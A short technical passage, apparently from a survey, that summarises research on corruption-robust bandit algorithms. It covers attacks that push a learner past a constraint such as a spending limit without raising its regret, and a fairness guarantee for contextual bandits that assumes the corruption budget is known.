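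Other harms don't affect the reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* points out that the usual corruption bounds don't cover violations of constraints, such as a spending limit. An attacker could push a learner over such a limit without increasing its regret. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds a separate guarantee for fairness. Its learner requires stronger evidence before it favours one arm over another, because corrupted rewards make the comparison less certain. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows C.
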